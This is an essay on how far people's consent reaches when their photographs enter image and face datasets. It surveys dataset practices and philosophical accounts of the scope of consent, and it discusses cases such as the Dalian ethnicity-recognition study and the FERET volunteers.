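# Consent to later uses of photographs in image datasets, and how to state the permitted purposes

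## From a photograph to a dataset and its later uses

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, usually labeled, that researchers and companies use to build and test computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Many datasets include pictures of people. Some of these people posed for a researcher who explained the project, but many more put a picture online, or appeared in someone else's, for reasons unrelated to research. In either case, the picture can later be used for purposes nobody described to them, which raises the question of whether anything they agreed to covers those uses. In *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, Hanley and colleagues (2020) conclude that even when people agree to be in a dataset, "they do not necessarily consent to all possible uses of a dataset". They advise creators to specify the scope of the dataset's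 purposes to the people in it.

An image subject is a person whom others can recognise in a picture in a dataset. The dataset creator is the person or organisation that collects, labels and releases the pictures. A later use is anything that the creator or anyone else does with a picture after it is taken or collected.

### Training, evaluation and the face tasks

Developers use a dataset either to train a model or to evaluate one. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) illustrates training with pictures of apples and oranges. A developer collects thousands of them, labels each one, and runs algorithms that analyze the pictures statistically to produce a model, a program that can tell the two fruits apart in pictures it has never processed. Evaluation tests how well the finished model performs. Facebook used separate datasets to train and evaluate DeepFace, its 2014 face recognition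 model. It trained the model on four million profile pictures of more than 4,000 people, according to *About Face*, a survey of face datasets (Raji and Fried, 2021). The model then scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public dataset of faces from the web.

Raji and Fried also distinguish the tasks that such models perform. Face detection locates a face in a picture without establishing whose it is. Face verification compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification compares a picture with a store of pictures and returns the closest matches, as in a police search of mugshots. Facial analysis sorts faces by characteristics such as age, gender and expression. One photograph can be used for all of these tasks, but a person might willingly let it be used to help cameras find faces and refuse to let it be used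 to identify people in a crowd.

### The stages of a picture's life

*From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical events photographer, Jordan, who uploads pictures of weddings, birthday parties and concerts to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Jordan decides when to take each picture and whether to upload it. A wedding guest usually knows about the camera but may never hear of the upload. In public places, people may not know about the camera either. Hanley and colleagues note that the creators of UnConstrained College Students, a dataset shot at long range on a campus, presented the students' unawareness as part of the dataset's value. The makers of DukeMTMC also filmed students on a campus without notifying them.

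The dataset creator decides whether to collect a photograph, usually by web scraping, the automated copying of pictures or their addresses from websites. The people pictured learn nothing of it. Scheuerman and colleagues examined 125 datasets of people made from public material. They found that 98 drew on websites, 101 included ordinary people, and only two mentioned any consent. The creators of FACEBOOK100 had permission from 50 subjects and possibly from their friends. The creators of Flickr1024 had asked the copyright holders, who may not be the people in the pictures. The sample left out everything shot in a studio, so the proportion can't be applied to image datasets in general. Some creators may also have asked for consent without mentioning it in their papers, though they would have had good reason to mention it.

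*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in scraped datasets, lists four parties: a curator who releases the web addresses of pictures with captions, a user who downloads the pictures, an owner who put the picture on a web page, and a host that stores it. The wedding guest has none of these roles. Jordan can at least take the picture down, which stops new downloads from that address but doesn't remove existing copies.

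The creator then chooses the label categories, and paid annotators or software apply them, again without involving the guest. A label can be a name, an age or an opinion. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, has forty attributes per picture, including "double chin" and "attractive", which Raji and Fried single out.

When creators release a dataset, they set the terms of use that its users must accept. In the sample of 125 datasets studied by Scheuerman and colleagues, these terms mostly protected the creator. The terms of 48 datasets prohibited commercial use and those of 23 prohibited use without attribution, but only three datasets had terms against violations of ethics or privacy. Anyone could download 75 of the datasets without filling in a form. Where a form was required, the creator kept the record of who held the pictures, and the researchers found no published list of users.

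People outside the original project now decide how the pictures are used. Some build derivatives, which are new datasets or models made from an existing dataset. Researchers at the University of Washington started from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr pictures intended for object recognition. They used a face detector to discard pictures without faces, dropped accounts with few pictures to keep several of the same person, and released the result as MegaFace, for face recognition. Another group then drew DiveFace from MegaFace. When MegaFace's creators retracted (withdrew) it in 2020, DiveFace continued with the same pictures, now taken directly from YFCC100M. If a guest's picture was among them, its use would have changed from object recognition to face recognition, most likely without the guest hearing of either.

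Such chains are ordinary. At least 20 datasets extend Labeled Faces in the Wild, according to Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. That count comes from work by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, who analysed nearly 1,000 papers citing three face and person datasets and named derivatives among the main sources of ethical trouble after release. Researchers were still making derivatives in 2026:

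- *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) introduces test sets made by editing faces from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild with an AI model. No ethics board reviewed the work, and the reason given is that the pictures came from public sources.
- *SEEC* (2026), a dataset of eye regions cropped from several older datasets, takes more care. Its creators release crops only where the source's terms allow it. Those terms, though, bind one dataset creator to another and may reflect nothing that the subjects agreed to.
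- *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports an audit of WebFace42M, which is no longer distributed, from a copy downloaded in December 2024. The auditors realised that their own check could link a person across two datasets, "a linkage to which they did not consent", and so published only aggregate rates.

Whoever holds a copy also decides what to train on it. Deleting a picture after training does not delete what the model learned from it. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that only complete retraining is sure to do that, and companies resist the cost. A deleted picture can also still influence another dataset. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a study of computer-generated faces, notes that such faces are commonly made with generators trained on real ones. One common source of real faces is CASIA-WebFace, whose creators took 494,414 pictures of 10,575 people from the film site IMDb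 without asking them.

Deployment, the use of a finished model in the world, is the last stage and the hardest for the person photographed to see. Companies once sold face recognition as complete software packages. According to Raji and Fried, they now offer it through application programming interfaces, online connections that let any developer add a ready-made model to a product. The developer chooses the purpose. Often neither the dataset creator nor the model's maker knows what it is, and the person photographed has no practical way to find out.

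### Informed consent and what a person agrees to

*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists the three standard elements of valid consent in research ethics: information, comprehension and voluntariness. The person must know enough about the study to decide, receive that information in a form they can understand, and agree without coercion or undue influence. Voluntariness also includes the freedom to withdraw later.

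Scraping fails at the first element, information, because people cannot weigh a project they have never heard of. A signed form can fail as well. Researchers who trained a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces had informed consent from their subjects, but critics objected that such a model could help the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. Andrews and colleagues cite this case when discussing whether participants knew enough. They see a threat to voluntariness in attempts to reduce racial bias in datasets by soliciting homeless people of colour, for whom the money may work as an inducement. To improve comprehension, they recommend plain language, because the public understands AI technologies poorly.

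Even a fully informed person consents only to something specific. They may consent to the photograph, to its inclusion in a dataset, or to one use of that dataset, and none of these implies the next. Jordan's wedding guest consented at most to the photograph. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026), a security study that recorded 24 volunteers on video calls, used separate consent questions for the recording and for printing cropped, low-resolution images of the volunteer's face in the paper's figures. Volunteers were also asked to confirm that the full videos would stay private and that the researchers could not use the images for anything else without asking.

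Unlike those volunteers, who agreed to a study, the students in *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) agreed to be part of a dataset. They chose which sensors to wear and whether to appear on audio and video, and they explicitly consented to the use of the recordings in academic publications and to controlled research reuse under a data usage agreement. "Controlled research reuse" covers many possible studies, and whether agreeing to that category means agreeing to every study in it depends on one's theory of what consent covers.

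Copyright complicates the question of consent. The photographer usually owns it and can let others reuse the picture by choosing a Creative Commons licence. Fabris and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, observe that face recognition researchers often treat such a licence as settling intellectual property, consent and ethics together. The practice continues in *Beyond Real Faces*, which calls FFHQ, a dataset of openly licensed portraits, a step forward in the use of data acquired with consent because the photographers had chosen licences permitting reuse. Andrews and colleagues call the same dataset nonconsensual. Their position is stronger, because the licence records a decision by the photographer, who is not the person pictured unless the picture is a selfie.

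### From photo shoots to web searches

Researchers used to normally ask people before putting their photographs in a dataset. Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, with about 145 million pictures of 17.7 million people, and compared their sources, sizes and tasks across four periods. Until 1995, researchers hired models and photographers and worked with small datasets. The second period began in 1996 with FERET, a government-funded dataset that took 15 photography sessions over three years to build. Papers from those years often mention informed consent, and the report on one government test in 2000 describes its subjects as unpaid volunteers who knew why they were there.

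The third period began in 2007 with Labeled Faces in the Wild. Models trained on studio portraits performed poorly when the lighting or pose changed, and the web offered photographs of faces in varied lighting and poses at almost no cost. From 2014, DeepFace and deep learning created demand for far more photographs. The average dataset grew from 2,032 photographs in the first period to 2.6 million in the fourth.

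The share of datasets with subject consent fell from over 86% in the second period to 8.7% in the fourth, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields’ ethical backslide*. The Hustle, a business newsletter, instead describes the 8.7% as the share of face data sources that were consented photo shoots. If so, the figure measures where the pictures came from as a proxy for consent, and it may miss people who agreed in another way, such as volunteers who sent in their own pictures. The drop is large enough that there would still be a decline even if the figure missed many such people. Raji attributed the decline to scale in Karen Hao's *This is how we lost control of our faces* (2021): "You just can't keep track of a million faces."

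The survey stops at 2019, so its "latest" period doesn't cover datasets made since. A later audit overlaps with the survey but uses a different measure. *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2023) scored 52 face datasets, with one point each for institutional approval, subject consent and a way to remove or correct one's data. Most scored zero or one, and only Casual Conversations, a Facebook dataset, scored three. The audit gave no points for anything undocumented, so some zeros may reflect poor record-keeping.

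### Creation, composition, distribution and purpose

Hanley and colleagues examined where ethical problems arise in the making of a dataset. They picked 14 datasets of people that were either widely used or publicly criticised, read the academic papers and press coverage, and sorted the complaints into four components. Eleven of the 14 datasets had already gone offline, but because of how the datasets were chosen, that figure is weak evidence of how often creators withdraw datasets. The four components are the more useful result.

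Creation covers finding and labelling the pictures, and missing consent first becomes apparent at this stage. Composition is what the dataset contains, including its labels and its balance of groups. In ImageNet, a very large general dataset, 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people were potentially offensive. Distribution covers access and terms of use. In MegaFace, the authors' example, 69% of the pictures had licences that prohibited commercial use, but companies obtained the dataset anyway. The authors suggest that creators of sensitive datasets review each request for access and reject those that do not match the dataset's purpose.

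A dataset's purpose is the reason it exists and the uses it is meant for. A purpose can be objectionable in itself, as in their example of a face dataset built to pick out gay people. More often, they argue, purpose is "relational", meaning that the problem lies in how the purpose fits the way the creator made, filled or distributed the dataset. The same set of faces may work well for generating artificial portraits but produce a biased system when someone trains a recognition model on it.

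The same is true of consent. Suppose volunteers agree to help test face detection. Their consent is adequate until somebody uses their pictures to train an identification model, which the consent form doesn't cover. A creator can therefore certify the consent behind a dataset only for given purposes, which is why the authors want creators to recheck the other three components with the purpose in mind. That check requires a stated purpose, and Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, complain that institutions gather millions of pictures of people "often for unstated purposes". Creators also cannot list every use in advance, as Gebru and colleagues (2018) concede in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. Andrews and colleagues would have creators write a purpose statement before they collect anything, partly because creators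 could adapt a later statement to fit whatever data they had collected.

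## What decides how far a person's consent reaches

Even a purpose stated before collection leaves room for argument about what it includes. Suppose a university researcher invites a volunteer to a studio. The volunteer reads on an information sheet that the pictures are "for research on face recognition", signs it and poses. The researcher releases the pictures in a dataset, and over the next ten years other people put them to five uses:

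- Academics measure whether face recognition systems make more errors on darker skin.
- A phone maker trains the software that unlocks its handsets.
- A contractor trains a system that helps police identify people in camera footage.
- Another group of researchers adds a label for each person's ethnicity.
- A company trains an image generator, a model that makes new pictures, and it can reproduce the volunteer's face.

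The signature shows that the volunteer consented to something, but not which uses of the photographs they permitted. Philosophers use "scope of consent" to mean the range of actions that a person permits by consenting. Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is about what determines that range. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of an owner who lets a friend stay at a summer home. The owner has clearly consented to the friend's visit, but it is less clear whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog.

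### Three accounts of scope

Dougherty compares three accounts. On the mental account, consent is a state of mind. An action falls within a person's consent if and only if the person intends to release someone from a duty not to do it, and has no conflicting intention. Dougherty calls this the Permissive Intention Principle. The argument from autonomy for it is that consent matters because it lets people control the moral boundaries around them, and that control over whether to consent is worth little without control over what the consent covers.

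On the successful communication account, a volunteer must intend to permit an action and also communicate that permission to the researcher. The consent covers an action when the researcher correctly interprets the volunteer as intending to permit it, so it never covers an action the volunteer did not mean to allow. The argument for this account is that a person does not really control what others do unless they act because of that person's consent.

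Dougherty rejects that requirement. In Woodard's version of the argument, the owner of the summer home tells the friend to bring their dog, picturing a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. The owner has still consented to the Labrador, even if they privately meant to exclude Labradors, because public meaning outweighs private intention.

Dougherty's own view, the evidential account, treats consent as behaviour that deliberately expresses a person's will, whether by giving permission or by making a request. Evidence then fixes the scope, through what Dougherty calls the Due Diligence Principle. As Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets it out, an action is within the scope at a given time if three conditions hold:

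1. The person has consented and has not revoked the consent.
2. The available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person intends their behaviour to apply to this action.
3. The evidence that the other party would have after making the enquiries they owe also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence of what someone has consented to is reliable only if the giver and the receiver of consent must both reasonably accept that it bears on the interpretation. It can come from conventions, the setting or knowledge of the person, and higher stakes call for more of it. The argument for this account is that consent matters because the receiver can cite it to justify their actions to the giver.

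Dougherty and the reviewers write about houses, cars, surgery and sex, so the verdicts below apply their principles to a new kind of case. For most volunteers the three accounts would give similar answers, because most people mean roughly what others take them to mean. To show where the accounts differ, suppose that this volunteer takes "research" to mean university work, intends to rule out any measurement of skin tone, and intends to let the police benefit from the pictures, but mentions none of this. The researcher takes the sheet to cover all academic work on face recognition.

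| Later use | Mental account | Successful communication account | Evidential account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring errors by skin tone | Outside: the volunteer meant to exclude it | Outside: the researcher misread the volunteer's intention | Inside: an ordinary example of the stated research |
| Phone unlocking | Outside: the volunteer had only universities in mind | Outside: neither side took the sheet to cover a product | Outside, on the sheet alone |
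| Police identification | Inside: the volunteer meant to allow it | Outside: the researcher never learned of it | Outside: nothing supports it, and the stakes are high |
| Ethnicity labels | Outside, unless the volunteer meant to allow them | Outside, unless both sides understood that they were included | Doubtful, probably outside |
| Image generator | Outside: the volunteer had no intention that covers it | Outside: neither side had it in view | Outside: the sheet describes something else |

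The mental account gives the oddest results. It implies that the volunteer's consent covers the police contractor because of a thought that nobody knew about. Ichikawa describes a similar case from Dougherty, in which an anarchist is happy for anyone to use their car but has never told anybody. A joyrider who breaks in and takes the car still acts without consent. The mental account also implies that academics wrong the volunteer when they do what the sheet described.

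These conclusions about the evidence depend on the details of the case. The evidence for commercial use would be much stronger if the sheet had carried the phone maker's logo or the phone maker had paid for the session. Face datasets often carry labels for traits such as ethnicity, but this is weak evidence that consent covered ethnicity labels. Evidence counts only if both sides must reasonably accept it, and a member of the public has little reason to know how researchers label datasets. The error measurements do involve some sorting by skin tone, but a permanent ethnicity label in a public release goes further, because anyone who downloads it can train a model to sort people by ethnicity.

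None of the five users was in the studio, so it is unclear whom the volunteer gave permission to. A person can give permission to a whole group, including members they have never met, so the volunteer could have permitted "researchers" in general. The sheet does not specify who may use the photographs. A reader would probably infer "researchers" from the word "research", and that term fits the academics more readily than the phone maker.

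### Objections to the evidential account

Ichikawa mainly objects that Dougherty turns duties of care into facts about consent. For example, a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether the patient has understood. Most people would conclude that the patient may have consented and that the doctor ought to check. Under the Due Diligence Principle, the patient has not yet consented to the biopsy, because the evidence is too weak. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks, the consent covers the biopsy, although the patient has done nothing further. Ichikawa prefers to treat care and consent separately, so that a doctor who goes ahead without checking is careless but has not operated without consent if the patient did agree.

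The difference affects what the volunteer could complain about. Suppose the academics were unsure whether the sheet covered their error measurements and went ahead anyway. On Ichikawa's view, they may have had consent but been careless in relying on it. On Dougherty's view, if there was a real gap in the evidence, the use fell outside the consent. On both views they should have checked first, so the dispute matters more for assigning blame than for deciding how to run a dataset.

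Ichikawa also objects that the principle gives too much weight to preferences that people might have. In a xenophobic town, some patients may not intend to let a foreign-trained doctor treat them. Until the doctor investigates, the evidence doesn't show which patients feel this way, so under the principle even a patient with no such prejudice would not have consented to treatment by that doctor. A dataset creator would face the same burden if some volunteers might object to the nationality of the researchers handling their pictures. Dougherty could answer that a doctor need not reasonably treat possible prejudice as evidence. That answer depends mostly on the word "reasonably", and this dependence troubles Bromwich (2023) in *The Scope of Consent*, a review with the same title as the book. The principle gives no criterion for reasonable evidence, adequate investigation or high stakes, so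 people who disagree about those will disagree about the scope too. Dougherty concedes in the book that relying on intuitions about reasonableness makes the principle less explanatory.

Woodard raises the same difficulty from the side of the people in a dispute. Philosophers stipulate the facts of the cases they invent, and Woodard compares them to examiners with the answer key. A volunteer and a phone maker don't have the facts settled for them in this way. Woodard also objects to a mismatch in the account, which gives people control over whether they consent, since consent must be deliberate, but not over what their consent covers. Dougherty is tentatively willing to remove the mismatch by allowing accidental consent, but hesitates because nobody should be able to cite another person's negligent behaviour to justify sex. Woodard replies that Dougherty's view already lets people consent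 by mistake to an act they misunderstood. Woodard also thinks Dougherty overlooks another option for defenders of the intention requirement, who can deny that there was any consent in the Labrador type of case and hold that the other person was blameless for acting on what looked like consent.

Bromwich defends the successful communication account. In one example, someone leaves a friend a note offering the use of a car, and the note slips behind a shelf. Dougherty finds it implausible that the owner consents only once the friend reads the note. Bromwich answers that a friend who has never seen the note has no good reason to think they may take the car, and so can't use the note to justify taking it. Dataset users are often in the friend's position. A company may download the pictures without the information sheet, and it would then have no grounds for believing that the volunteer had agreed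 to commercial use, even if they had. Whichever account is right, dataset creators should therefore keep the wording of the consent with the pictures.

The evidential account still seems the most useful of the three for photographs. It protects researchers from objections nobody voiced, and volunteers from interpretations that only the researcher had in mind. Its vagueness is a drawback, though clearer wording on the consent sheet would remove much of it.

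### Background norms and unmentioned details

Neil Manson (2018), in a reference entry also titled *The Scope of Consent*, starts close to the mental account but shows why intention alone cannot fix the scope. In his example, a patient lets a clinician take blood, and the clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. The patient did not know where the syringe was made, and so could not have specifically intended to permit the use of a Scottish one. If consent covered only the features people specifically intended, it would never cover any action, because every action has countless features nobody has considered.

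Manson's solution depends on which actions existing norms already prohibit without consent. The patient must know about the needle and intend to allow it, because puncturing someone's skin requires consent. They don't need to know that the needle is Scottish, because using a Scottish object doesn't require consent. A person's consent therefore covers the otherwise prohibited actions that they have the power to permit and intend to permit, when done by the people they intend to permit.

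By this test, the volunteer doesn't need to know which programming language the academics use. Whether a company can reproduce their face is different, because many people believe they have some claim over their likeness. The test can also clarify what people disagree about when they argue over wording. If a use would infringe none of the volunteer's claims, it needs no consent, so two people who disagree about error measurements may really disagree about what claims anyone has over a picture of themselves.

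Manson describes ordinary consent as "open-but-bounded". A customer who asks for five red apples leaves open which ones the shopkeeper picks, but has not asked for green ones. Manson applies this to biobanks, which store blood and tissue samples for research. A participant can permit research in general without knowing the individual studies, but that permission does not cover selling the data or letting the police or insurers use it. By the same reasoning, consent would cover the error measurements but not use by the police contractor. Manson adds that informed consent in medicine may demand more than consent as such, because it carries further duties to give people specific information.

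Shared background also sets time limits that nobody states. Someone who agrees to a kiss has not agreed to one twenty years later, even if neither person mentioned a date. Datasets have no settled custom about how long consent lasts, and researchers in 2026 were still altering faces from a collection released in 2007. A volunteer might reasonably assume that "research" meant a project that would end.

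Philosophers disagree about whether an unstated restriction limits a volunteer's consent. Manson imagines a patient with a phobia of Scottish objects. If the patient tells the clinician about it, the clinician may not use a Scottish syringe. If the patient could easily speak up but stays silent, philosophers who treat consent as a state of mind conclude that the clinician wrongs the patient by using the syringe, perhaps blamelessly, while those who treat consent as a public act see no wrong. Manson leaves the dispute open, but suggests that people ought to signal when their wishes differ from what everyone would otherwise assume.

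### How little a person must understand

Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that for consent to be valid, meaning that it successfully waives a right, a person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. A patient who thinks that a doctor wants to "draw" their blood with a pencil has not consented to a needle, because doctor and patient do not share an understanding of which right the patient is waiving. Understanding the risks and purposes is not a separate requirement.

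General words make shared understanding harder to judge. In one of their cases a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm. He agrees, imagining the thin needle of a blood test, and doesn't look at the equipment. The doctor uses a much larger biopsy needle, which he would have refused. Three outcomes are possible:

- If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle and the doctor meant the biopsy needle, he consented to the biopsy needle, however much it surprised him.
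- If he took it to mean a blood-test needle and she meant any medical needle, he consented only to a blood-test needle.
- If he took it to mean a blood-test needle and she meant the biopsy needle, communication failed and he consented to nothing.

"Face recognition" is also ambiguous, because it can mean verification, identification or both. A volunteer who took it to mean any matching of faces has permitted identification research, even if they were picturing someone unlocking a phone. Suppose instead that the volunteer took it to mean only verification. If the researcher meant both, the volunteer permitted only verification. If the researcher meant only identification, the two misunderstood each other, and the researcher has no valid consent for the dataset.

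Missing information can also invalidate consent, but Millum and Bromwich attribute the fault to the person asking. In their example, a doctor tells a cancer patient about two risks of an experimental injection. If nobody knows of any other risk, the patient's consent is valid even if more exist. If the doctor knows of a third and withholds it, the consent is invalid, although the patient understands just as much in both cases. The doctor has taken control of the patient's decision, which Bromwich and Millum (2013) class as a form of fraud. By the same reasoning, a researcher who had already promised the pictures to the police contractor and left this off the sheet could lose the volunteer's consent even for academic work, while a researcher with no such plan would keep it.

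One argument for this low bar is that a stricter one would invalidate the consent of many people in clinical research. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, note that studies often find that these people poorly understand the risks and even the experimental nature of the treatment. On the standard view, consent is valid only if people understand what researchers disclose, so those people did not validly consent. But the low bar applies only to validity. Millum and Bromwich accept that a consent process can also protect people's interests and help them decide well, and that people may need to know far more for those purposes. A dataset creator therefore could not cite them in defence of a vague information sheet.

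A user can also act in good faith on invalid consent. Millum and Bromwich discuss a person who is asked to lend a lawn blower, hears "lawn mower", and agrees. The borrower does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if the borrower had asked to keep it, the owner would have reason to ask for it back after discovering the mistake. An academic who innocently relied on a sheet that a volunteer had misunderstood would likewise deserve no blame, but the volunteer would have reason to ask for their pictures to be removed from the dataset.

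### General words and uses that nobody imagined

The phone maker can reasonably argue that the sheet permits its use of the pictures. The volunteer agreed to general wording, phone unlocking is face recognition, and companies do research, as universities do. Nobody rushed the volunteer, who could have asked whether companies would use the pictures, or could have written "universities only" next to the signature. If people must signal unusual restrictions, as Manson suggests, the volunteer should bear the consequences of keeping quiet.

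This argument works for the error measurements. Others could not guess that a volunteer silently dislikes skin-tone research, and ordinary research would become impossible if hidden exceptions counted. The argument works less well for the phone maker. The researcher chose the general words and could easily have made them precise, while the volunteer would have needed some idea of how datasets circulate to know what to ask. Under Dougherty's principle, the person who wants to act also has the duty to enquire, so "you could have asked" applies at least as strongly to the researcher. General words also don't cover everything that fits them. Millum and Bromwich remark that Vincent would agree that a gramophone needle is a needle, but he has not agreed to have one in his arm.

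The opposite argument is that nobody can permit a use neither side had in mind, because agreement seems to require knowing what one is agreeing to. If the volunteer posed before image generators could reproduce a particular person's face, neither the volunteer nor the researcher could have been thinking of such a generator. On this view, the consent cannot cover it.

The conclusion is right, but the principle behind it would exclude far too much. Suppose the academics tested a recognition method invented eight years after the photo session. Neither side had that method in mind, yet testing it is clearly research on face recognition. Manson distinguishes agreeing to something from permitting it. The patient never agreed to a Scottish syringe but did permit the act that involved one. The volunteer needs to have had in mind only the kind of act, described in the way that makes it a matter for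 consent. Making new pictures of a particular person is a different kind of act from studying how machines recognise faces, so the generator is outside the consent. It would be outside even if both sides had known about generators at the time.

### Foreseeing a use and permitting it

A person can expect a use of their photograph without consenting to it. The volunteer might have expected some of the later uses, since anyone who follows the news could guess that companies and police forces are interested in public face datasets. Millum and Bromwich describe an owner who promises to think about lending a car. The would-be borrower correctly predicts that the owner will say yes and takes the car without waiting for an answer. The owner is rightly outraged, because even an accurate prediction of consent does not replace consent.

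Suppose the sheet had explicitly warned, "We cannot control what others do with the pictures after release." A volunteer who read this and signed could not later accuse the researcher of hiding the danger. In Millum and Bromwich's terms, the warning helps keep the researcher from controlling the decision by withholding facts. But a warning about a risk does not permit others to cause the harm, just as a sign about pickpockets does not permit theft. The volunteer accepted a risk by letting the researcher publish, but did not give the contractor permission.

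Manson observes that "may" is the ordinary word for what an act of consent permits, but it also expresses possibility. "Others may use your pictures for different purposes" could be a forecast or a grant of permission, and a volunteer who reads it as a forecast has not given permission. A creator who wants permission has to name the users and what they will be free to do. To warn people instead, the creator can write "might" and, if the dataset's terms prohibit the use, say so.

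### The Dalian portraits and other people's claims

Even with better wording, a person's consent normally lifts only the duties that others owe to that person. Manson gives the example of parents, who can permit medical treatment for their own child but not for anyone else's. The study from the previous section, in which researchers trained algorithms to distinguish Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces, shows why this limit matters for photographs.

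Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, 2018) looked for the parts of the face that best predict ethnicity. They used portraits of 300 students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, a hundred from each of three ethnic groups. Coda Story's 2019 report on the paper puts the number of photographs at over 7,000. The best region covered the eyes, nose and mouth and was 78% accurate, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. Wang and colleagues found such regions unsuitable for general face recognition. They also wrote, in a passage Needham quoted for Reuters, that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security". By then China had detained around a million Uyghurs, and Chinese companies were selling police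 software that raised an alarm when a camera detected a Uyghur face. China denies mistreating Uyghurs.

It is unclear whether the students gave informed consent, although Andrews and colleagues assume they did. Wang and colleagues' paper does not mention consent. James Leibold, a scholar of ethnicity in China, told Coda Story that the students may not have been fully aware of how researchers would use their data. IPVM later obtained two documents that Wang and colleagues had sent to Wiley, the publisher. One was an undated, unsigned consent form that described the research's purpose only as non-commercial and did not mention identifying ethnic groups. The other was an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, dated two months after the paper was submitted.

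One of the researchers, Wanquan Liu, had worked at Curtin University in Australia. Curtin concluded in August 2021 that Liu had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethical approval. Times Higher Education's *Chinese facial recognition scholar ‘ignored questions, went home’* describes the finding more narrowly, as a failure to provide evidence of either. On that account, someone in Dalian could still have asked the students. *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study* (Belot, 2021) reported that Curtin pressed for a retraction several times without success.

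Wiley instead published a note under the paper's title in January 2022. According to *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), the researchers had received "ethics and consent approval" from Dalian Minzu University, while Curtin had neither known of the work nor approved it. Wiley removed Liu's Curtin affiliation. The note establishes which university approved the study, but that approval is separate from the students' consent, and the note does not describe what the students read or signed.

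The date of the photographs is uncertain. Wang and colleagues gave it as 2014, but *Expression of Concern* (2020) notes that pictures from the same dataset had apparently featured in a 2010 article. A corrected version, *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), adds a 2012 master's thesis that appears to include one of the faces. If the earlier dates are right, a form from 2014 could not have covered the original photography, and consent given in 2010 would have to cover a study published eight years later. IPVM reports that the engineering association IEEE retracted a separate study based on the face database. The database no longer existed, and the researchers had not answered whether they had consent.

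Even if every student signed the form that IPVM obtained, that would not show consent to ethnicity recognition. A "non-commercial" purpose excludes the phone maker in the volunteer's case but hardly describes the research. Students recruited by ethnic group might have guessed the aim, but that would not mean they consented to it.

Even if all 300 students had read a full description and freely agreed, they could have waived only their own claims over their portraits. Other Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans would still have had a claim against being persecuted with such a system. Leibold warned that the research could harm minority communities in China through racial profiling, and that concern does not depend on what the students signed. Curtin University's objections also went beyond consent. In its *Four Corners report*, a response to a television investigation, the university condemned any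 use of AI for ethnic profiling that harms or persecutes people.

Wiley defended the paper in 2019, arguing that it was about a technology, not an application, and that face recognition research benefits from including people who are not white. Including more groups can make recognition fairer, and so might the volunteer's error measurements. But the Dalian researchers were predicting ethnicity, and they had found the regions that worked best for this were unsuitable for recognising individuals. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven who campaigned for the retraction, calls the view that technology is neutral "moral disengagement".

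Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had applied the paper's results, which weakens any claim that this study caused harm. But the students' consent still could not justify the risk to other people, because the students had no authority to accept it for them. This objection does not require consent from every Uyghur, since research often affects people who never took part in it, and that alone does not make it wrong. The case against the Dalian study depends on how likely ethnicity recognition was to assist persecution and how much harm that would do. The volunteer's police contractor would face the same question about the people in the camera footage, even with the volunteer's written permission for police use.

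## The FERET and JAFFE volunteers whose portraits were exhibited as art

The volunteer in the previous section was invented, but FERET and JAFFE hold portraits of real volunteers, who posed for researchers in the 1990s. In 2019 an artist and a scholar exhibited some of those portraits in a gallery, apparently without anyone asking the people in them. Unlike people whose pictures researchers scraped from the web, these volunteers had at least agreed to be photographed for research. The exhibitors wanted to warn the public about face datasets, so they were acting partly on behalf of people like the volunteers.

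### What the volunteers agreed to

FERET (Face Recognition Technology) was a programme of the US Defense Department's counterdrug office. It aimed to develop face recognition for security, intelligence and police staff, according to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, a history by NIST, the US standards institute that now distributes the pictures. The dataset has 14,126 images of 1,199 people, taken between August 1993 and July 1996.

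Most of the early sessions took place at George Mason University. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) describes a photographer working with two assistants. One assistant briefed each volunteer and collected a signed release form, while the other directed the volunteer's head into the required poses. The form described the project as research on "automated means for face recognition", a milder description than the programme's own aim. It promised to keep the volunteers' identities confidential, but volunteers also accepted that their pictures "may be published in reports documenting the results of this research". A digit in each picture's file name showed whether the picture could be published.

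Researchers who want the pictures today must sign NIST's *Color FERET Database Release Agreement*. They may not pass the database on, "whether for profit or not". They may print its images only in technical publications about face recognition research, and no more than 15 at a time. These terms follow the volunteers' form closely.

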